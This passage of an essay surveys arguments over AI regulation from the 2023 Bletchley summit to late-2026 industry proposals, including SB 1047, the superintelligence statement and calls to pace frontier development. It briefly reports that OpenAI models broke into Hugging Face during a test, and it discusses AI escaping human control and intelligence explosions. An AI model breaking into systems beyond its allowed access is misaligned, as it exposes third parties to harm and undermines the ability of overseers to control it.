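The British government brought these disputes together at an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It limited the agenda to "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. On the first day, separate groups discussed misuse, unpredictable leaps in ability, loss of human control, and AI's effects on society, including bias and threats to elections. Musk attended, and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, interviewed him on the second evening. Musk no longer had to persuade politicians that the subject was serious, as he had to with the US governors in 2017.

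More than 100 civil society organizations and individuals, including trade unions and digital rights groups, criticized the summit in an open letter. They called it a missed opportunity because large companies had too much influence there, while the workers and communities most affected by AI had almost none. They wrote that AI was already harming millions of people, for example through software that helped to fire or watch them. Aidan Gomez, who ran the AI company Cohere, agreed that the summit should not neglect immediate risks to focus on doomsday scenarios.

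Swoboda and colleagues defended the summit's agenda by comparing it to climate summits, where governments concentrate on global warming instead of habitat loss or air pollution. The comparison explains why a summit needs a limited subject, but not why Britain chose this one. A better defense is that governments were dealing with other harms elsewhere. Two days before the summit, US President Joe Biden had issued an executive order that covered discrimination, fraud and lost jobs as well as tests of powerful models.

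The final declaration included concerns from both sides. In it, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI might cause "catastrophic" harm and also mentioned bias and privacy. Britain then asked Bengio to lead an international scientific report on AI's risks.

US Vice President Kamala Harris made a version of the present-harms argument in a speech at the American embassy in London on the summit's first day. She accepted that AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons could endanger humanity's existence, but argued that other threats already felt existential to the people they affected. Her examples were an elderly man who loses his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit images, and a young father in prison because a biased face recognition system identified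 the wrong person.

Crawford had written in 2016 that "the threats are here". Harris made a similar point, but she did not call the fear of extinction a distraction, and she asked governments to act on both. She also applied "existential" to the fate of one person as well as the fate of the species, and the two call for different policies. Audits and a right of appeal might get the father out of prison, but an extinction could not be remedied afterward.

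## How are the replies used in disputes over AI law since 2024?

After 2023, lawmakers began writing binding rules for the most capable AI models, and skeptics turned their replies into objections to particular bills. Their most common objection has been that regulation would slow innovation, and they often add a charge of regulatory capture. Hardly anyone in these disputes still says that dangerous AI is centuries away. Competition with China was a minor point in 2017 but is now a standard argument against restrictions, and some people who warn about AI use it too.

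A new objection may resemble an old reply without coming from it. Officials worry about costs whenever they consider regulating an industry, so a governor can make Robert Atkinson's argument without having heard of him. The link is clearer when the same person or organization made the argument both times.

### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to prevent catastrophes caused by the largest AI models, and California's legislature passed it in August 2024. It applied mainly to models that cost at least $100 million to train. *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reports that developers would have had to give the state attorney general their safety plans and be able to turn off any model they directly controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm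 or an imminent threat to public safety. According to Fortune (2024), an earlier draft required annual audits and banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm".

Wiener called this "a light touch, basic safety bill". Elon Musk said California should probably pass it, and Yoshua Bengio wrote in Fortune (2024) that it was a "positive and reasonable step" that would encourage safety research.

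The most influential opponent was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose collection of labeled images had helped to start the boom in deep learning. Li (2024), in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, gave three reasons why the bill would hold back innovation:

- It would make developers liable for misuse of their models, although nobody can predict every use.
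- Its "kill switch" would discourage programmers from building on open models, since someone might later shut those models down.
- Universities, which depend on open models, would lose access to them.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, answered Li in an open letter. He pointed out that developers would not have to predict every use, only take reasonable precautions against a few severe harms, such as mass casualties and large cyberattacks. The kill switch is also a weak objection to the bill that reached the governor, because its shutdown rule did not cover copies outside the developer's control, such as those that others had downloaded. Li's concern about liability was more serious. A company that cannot supervise what strangers do with its model may decide not to share it. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Wiener had tried to reassure open-source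 developers by pointing to a $10 million threshold for "fine-tuning", or adapting an existing model, which would have spared most people who modify other developers' work.

Li also found it alarming that the bill did nothing about bias and deepfakes. Kate Crawford had raised similar harms in 2016, but to argue that fear of superintelligence was a distraction. Li's version is weaker as an objection to a bill, because a legislature can deal with different problems in different laws, as California did in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom said he had approved 17 laws on generative AI in 30 days, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

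Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun also opposed the bill. Ng told Fortune that there were sensible proposals for regulating AI but that this was not one of them. Both men thought governments should regulate the uses of AI, not the underlying technology. That approach works for software that screens job applicants, which does harm when an employer uses it, but less well for a model that does harm before release, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test.

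Li's reputation mattered in Washington. Eight members of Congress urged Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, a former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Fortune (2024) reported that they sided with Li. This was a new form of the expertise objection. Bengio was an expert too, so politicians who deferred to experts now had to choose between him and Li.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he gave these reasons:

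1. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might turn out to be equally dangerous. The public might therefore feel safer than it was.
2. It ignored how people used a model, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.
3. It might hold back innovation that benefits the public.
4. Rules should rest on evidence about what AI systems can do and how they are developing.

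Newsom's third reason is the innovation argument. His first is different, because if small models are dangerous too, the remedy would seem to be a broader law. Newsom also rejected the skeptics' main claim. He disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve" and wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. Musk had told the US governors much the same in 2017, but this is a common argument about any new danger, and nothing in the message suggests that Newsom got it from him.

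The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation had given its Luddite Award to AI "alarmists" in 2016. After the veto, its vice president, Daniel Castro, pointed to the narrower AI laws Newsom had signed. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, but imposes fewer duties than SB 1047 would have.

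### Vance in Paris

At the February 2025 summit in Paris, part of the international series that began at Bletchley Park, US vice president JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. In his *Remarks* (2025), he warned that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and compared AI to the steam engine and Bessemer steel. Atkinson's foundation had compared AI to shovels and tractors.

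Vance also said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Crawford had used the word "hand-wringing" in 2016, but Vance is very unlikely to have borrowed it from her. She wanted society to deal with racism and sexism in software, while he wanted power plants and chip factories and complained about image generators that had depicted George Washington as black. He did not use the present-harms argument either. Ng had warned about lost jobs, whereas Vance said that AI would never replace human beings.

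Vance also distrusted safety rules because, he said, the companies demanding them most aggressively were often those already ahead in the market. He wanted politicians to ask whether a rule would benefit the public or the company. He cited Europe's privacy law as a burden on small firms, saying it had led some companies to block European users.

R Street, a think tank that favors free markets, praised the speech in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* as a "full-throated rejection" of precautionary regulation. Vance was a little more cautious, saying that his approach did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window" (Hodges 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*). He argued mainly that excessive caution would do serious harm, which can be true whether the danger from AI is large or small. He did not try to show that AI could never escape human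 control.

### AI as normal technology

That April, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) made a much fuller case in *AI as Normal Technology*. They presented the title as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. They counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" did not mean unimportant. They rejected the picture of AI as "akin to a separate species", which they found in both hopeful and fearful visions of the future.

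Their prediction depends on the difference between inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to rearrange their buildings and their work. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to spread similarly, especially in fields such as medicine where mistakes are dangerous. Rodney Brooks had made this point in 2017. He also claimed that dangerous AI was centuries away, but their prediction did not depend on that claim, because they could accept that AI's abilities were improving fast and still expect its effects to take decades.

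They advised reducing uncertainty about AI and making society more resilient, meaning better able to limit damage and recover from it. They opposed drastic measures, such as letting only a few organizations build powerful models, because these would concentrate power and could make things worse if AI turned out to be normal. In 2016, White House officials had similarly looked for policies that made sense whether or not the fears were justified. Secure computer networks, for example, are useful against both criminals and a machine that escapes control.

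In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on Substack and LessWrong, oliviahelens disputed the central inference, arguing that slow effects do not make a technology normal. The essay granted that AI's effects might be gradual at first and that Narayanan and Kapoor were probably closer to right than wrong about jobs in 2035. It proposed asking instead whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. It accepted that their policies may be right, but for nearly the opposite reason: AI is so unusual that the West cannot risk weakening its defenses while adversaries improve their attacks.

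Slow adoption by hospitals and factories would not slow an AI company that uses its own models to build better ones. The company already has the computers and needs no customers, so Good's intelligence explosion could begin before most of the economy had changed. Limited computing power and the time needed for experiments might still prevent it, as François Chollet expected, but these would constrain research rather than adoption.

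Jotwell, a site where law professors review recent scholarship, noted that Narayanan and Kapoor's case against drastic measures does not extend to laws on harms AI already does, such as deepfakes and lost jobs. Their case is therefore an argument against some proposals of people who fear superintelligence, but not a general argument against regulating AI. In a course on AI policy, Aalborg University in Denmark tells students that the country can mostly adapt existing rules if AI is normal, but may need entirely new institutions if it is exceptional.

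### Celebrities sign again

Famous people from outside AI returned to the dispute in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. They included Prince Harry and Meghan, the businessman Richard Branson and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Susan Rice also signed. She had been national security adviser to Barack Obama, who in 2016 told his security team to worry less about superintelligence than about nearer threats.

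The same institute had organized both 2015 letters. The table compares them with the 2025 statement and with a July 2026 letter from AI company employees.

| Date | Who signed | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Many leading AI researchers, with Hawking and Musk | Research to make AI "robust and beneficial" |
| July 2015 | Thousands of AI and robotics researchers, with Hawking and Musk | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons |
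| October 2025 | Hinton, Bengio, Russell and other researchers, with politicians, entertainers and royalty | A ban on superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and the public supports it |
| July 2026 | Employees of AI companies | US help in building the means to slow AI development if necessary |

The October 2025 request was far more demanding than the January 2015 one. Oren Etzioni could sign the 2015 call for research and then dispute Musk's view of the danger, but anyone who signed the 2025 statement had to accept that superintelligence might be dangerous enough to ban. The objection that signatories lacked expertise was also less useful than before. A critic could fairly say that Prince Harry knew little about AI, but would still have to respond to Geoffrey Hinton, an AI researcher who also signed.

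The ban proposed in the statement might never end, because scientists may be unable to agree that a superintelligence is safe until someone has built and tested one. Some people would welcome a permanent ban, but the signatories had presented theirs as conditional. They also did not say who would enforce it. The ban on autonomous weapons would have been similarly hard to enforce, but governments had experience with weapons treaties, whereas superintelligence did not yet exist.

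### The companies ask for limits

By the summer of 2026, the strongest calls for a slowdown were coming from inside the AI industry. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, and Sam Altman said the incident had affected him "viscerally". He later told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

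A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the number grew quickly. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that they wanted the ability to slow down "if it ever becomes necessary". This was a much milder request than the pause Musk and others demanded in 2023.

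Many in the industry had a different concern. Willison (2026) quotes a rival letter from around the same time whose signatories defended openly available models as part of a long tradition of building on other people's work. Li had defended open models in similar terms two years earlier. Anthropic did not sign the letter. Amodei answered that his company had never wanted to ban open models. But he said authoritarian governments might build more powerful AI than the United States, and criminals might misuse it.

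In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies had to slow how fast they improved their models so that safety work could keep up. He said Anthropic's support for regulation had led people to accuse it of "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". Within days of the essay's publication, people made all three accusations again.

David Sacks, who had been the White House's AI chief until March and by then helped lead President Trump's council of science advisers, made the most detailed reply. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his argument that companies that feared superintelligence could simply "agree not to build it", and should not ask for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" or for a system of government approval. He said fear of lawsuits and pressure from customers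 already gave them reason to be careful. In an interview, he added that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

Sacks was right that a company does not need a law to slow itself down, but a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. Suppose two companies would both prefer a slow race to a fast one. Each still gains by speeding up, whatever the other does, so both speed up. They could agree to slow down, but antitrust law makes competitors wary of such agreements. This is why the companies wanted the government involved, although a real cartel could give the same reason.

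The liability he prefers works best for moderate harms. A company that expects to pay for the damage its product does has a good reason to prevent it. The European Union relies on the same incentive. From 9 December 2026, it applies strict product liability to software, so injured people don't have to prove that the maker was negligent. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Opponents of AI regulation also don't all want the same alternative. Li, for example, objected to SB 1047 partly because it made developers liable.

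Critics who favored regulation also distrusted Amodei. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him that commercial competition made AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for saying no regulation was needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Sacks cited the companies' self-interest to argue for fewer rules, while Karpf and Noah cited it to argue for rules that the companies do not write. Regulatory capture can be a good reason to reject a particular bill, but it does not show that AI is safe.

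Politicians of both parties were also losing patience with the warnings. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) quotes a letter in which the Republican senator Bernie Moreno complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". Mark Zuckerberg had called Musk's warnings irresponsible in 2017 for a similar reason. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, concluded instead that the public could not trust billionaires to keep it safe.

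### The proposals of November 2026

Amodei, Altman and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, all made proposals on 30 November, which VandeHei and Allen (2026) summarize in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Amodei wanted Congress to require risk assessments, independent audits and outside evaluators working inside the companies. To slow any intelligence explosion, he also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. He also wanted the government to have the power to block training or release.

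In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but proposed shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Companies would have to show that their safeguards worked before passing each limit. Burnham called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it.

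Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small models that companies adapt to their own needs. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) likewise suggested that the companies might want rules to block new competitors. The objection is good if the law covers small models. Lawmakers can avoid the problem with a threshold like SB 1047's, which a firm spending $50,000 to adapt an existing model would not have reached.

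But a threshold is open to Newsom's objection that the law ignores small models that may be dangerous. VandeHei and Allen make the same point in reply to Sacks, noting that safety advocates worry about models anyone can download and alter. Including small developers would cover more of the danger, but the law would cost them more than it costs Anthropic. Lawmakers can reduce this conflict by basing the duties on what a model can do, but then somebody has to pay for the testing.

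Other critics doubted that the companies meant what they wrote. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, wished that "there was someone who could do something about it". Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called OpenAI's proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits", because the limits would rise over time. Amodei could partly answer such critics, because Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. That is well short of the 60 to 90 days he wanted the law to require of everyone.

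Some people who fear AI more than Amodei does thought his plan was too weak. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argued that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development. He wanted to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

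### Old and new wording

| Argument | 2014 to 2017 | 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Atkinson: Musk's demon remark "takes us two steps back" | Vance: regulation "could kill a transformative industry" |
| Present harms | Crawford: "the threats are here" | Li: the bill ignores "bias and deepfakes" |
| Hype | Zuckerberg: people "drum up these doomsday scenarios" | Sacks: "this is becoming a panic" |
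| Expertise | Naam: the celebrities have not worked in AI | Pelosi, siding with Li: the bill is "ill informed" |
| Too far off | Brooks: "most likely, centuries" | Narayanan and Kapoor: AI's effects will take decades |
| Regulatory capture | Rare before company heads gave warnings in 2023 | Sacks: "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" |
| Competition with China | Ford: regulation might let China get ahead | Amodei: authoritarian states must not build AI first |

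The argument that advanced AI is too far off to worry about has changed most. A lawmaker in 2026 could hardly tell voters that nothing important would happen in their lifetimes, but skeptics still claim that society will have time to adapt. The objection about expertise has almost reversed. Skeptics used to complain that Musk and Hawking knew too little about AI to warn people about it, and now they complain that Amodei and Altman have too large a financial stake in it. Both complaints can be fair, but as Scott Alexander pointed out in 2015, someone who accepts both will have few people left to listen to.

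Ng, LeCun and Atkinson's foundation made these arguments in both periods. Vance and Sacks may have drawn theirs from the technology investors they knew, or from a general suspicion of regulation. Economists were describing how industries capture their regulators by the early 1970s, long before anyone applied the idea to AI.

The argument about China differs from the older replies because it does not require anyone to doubt the danger. A person who thinks superintelligence may kill everyone can still fear that a pause in the United States would only let China build it first. This is a strong objection to the United States pausing alone, but a much weaker one to an agreement that includes China, which signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023. Also, if nobody can control a superintelligence, it will not matter much which country built it.
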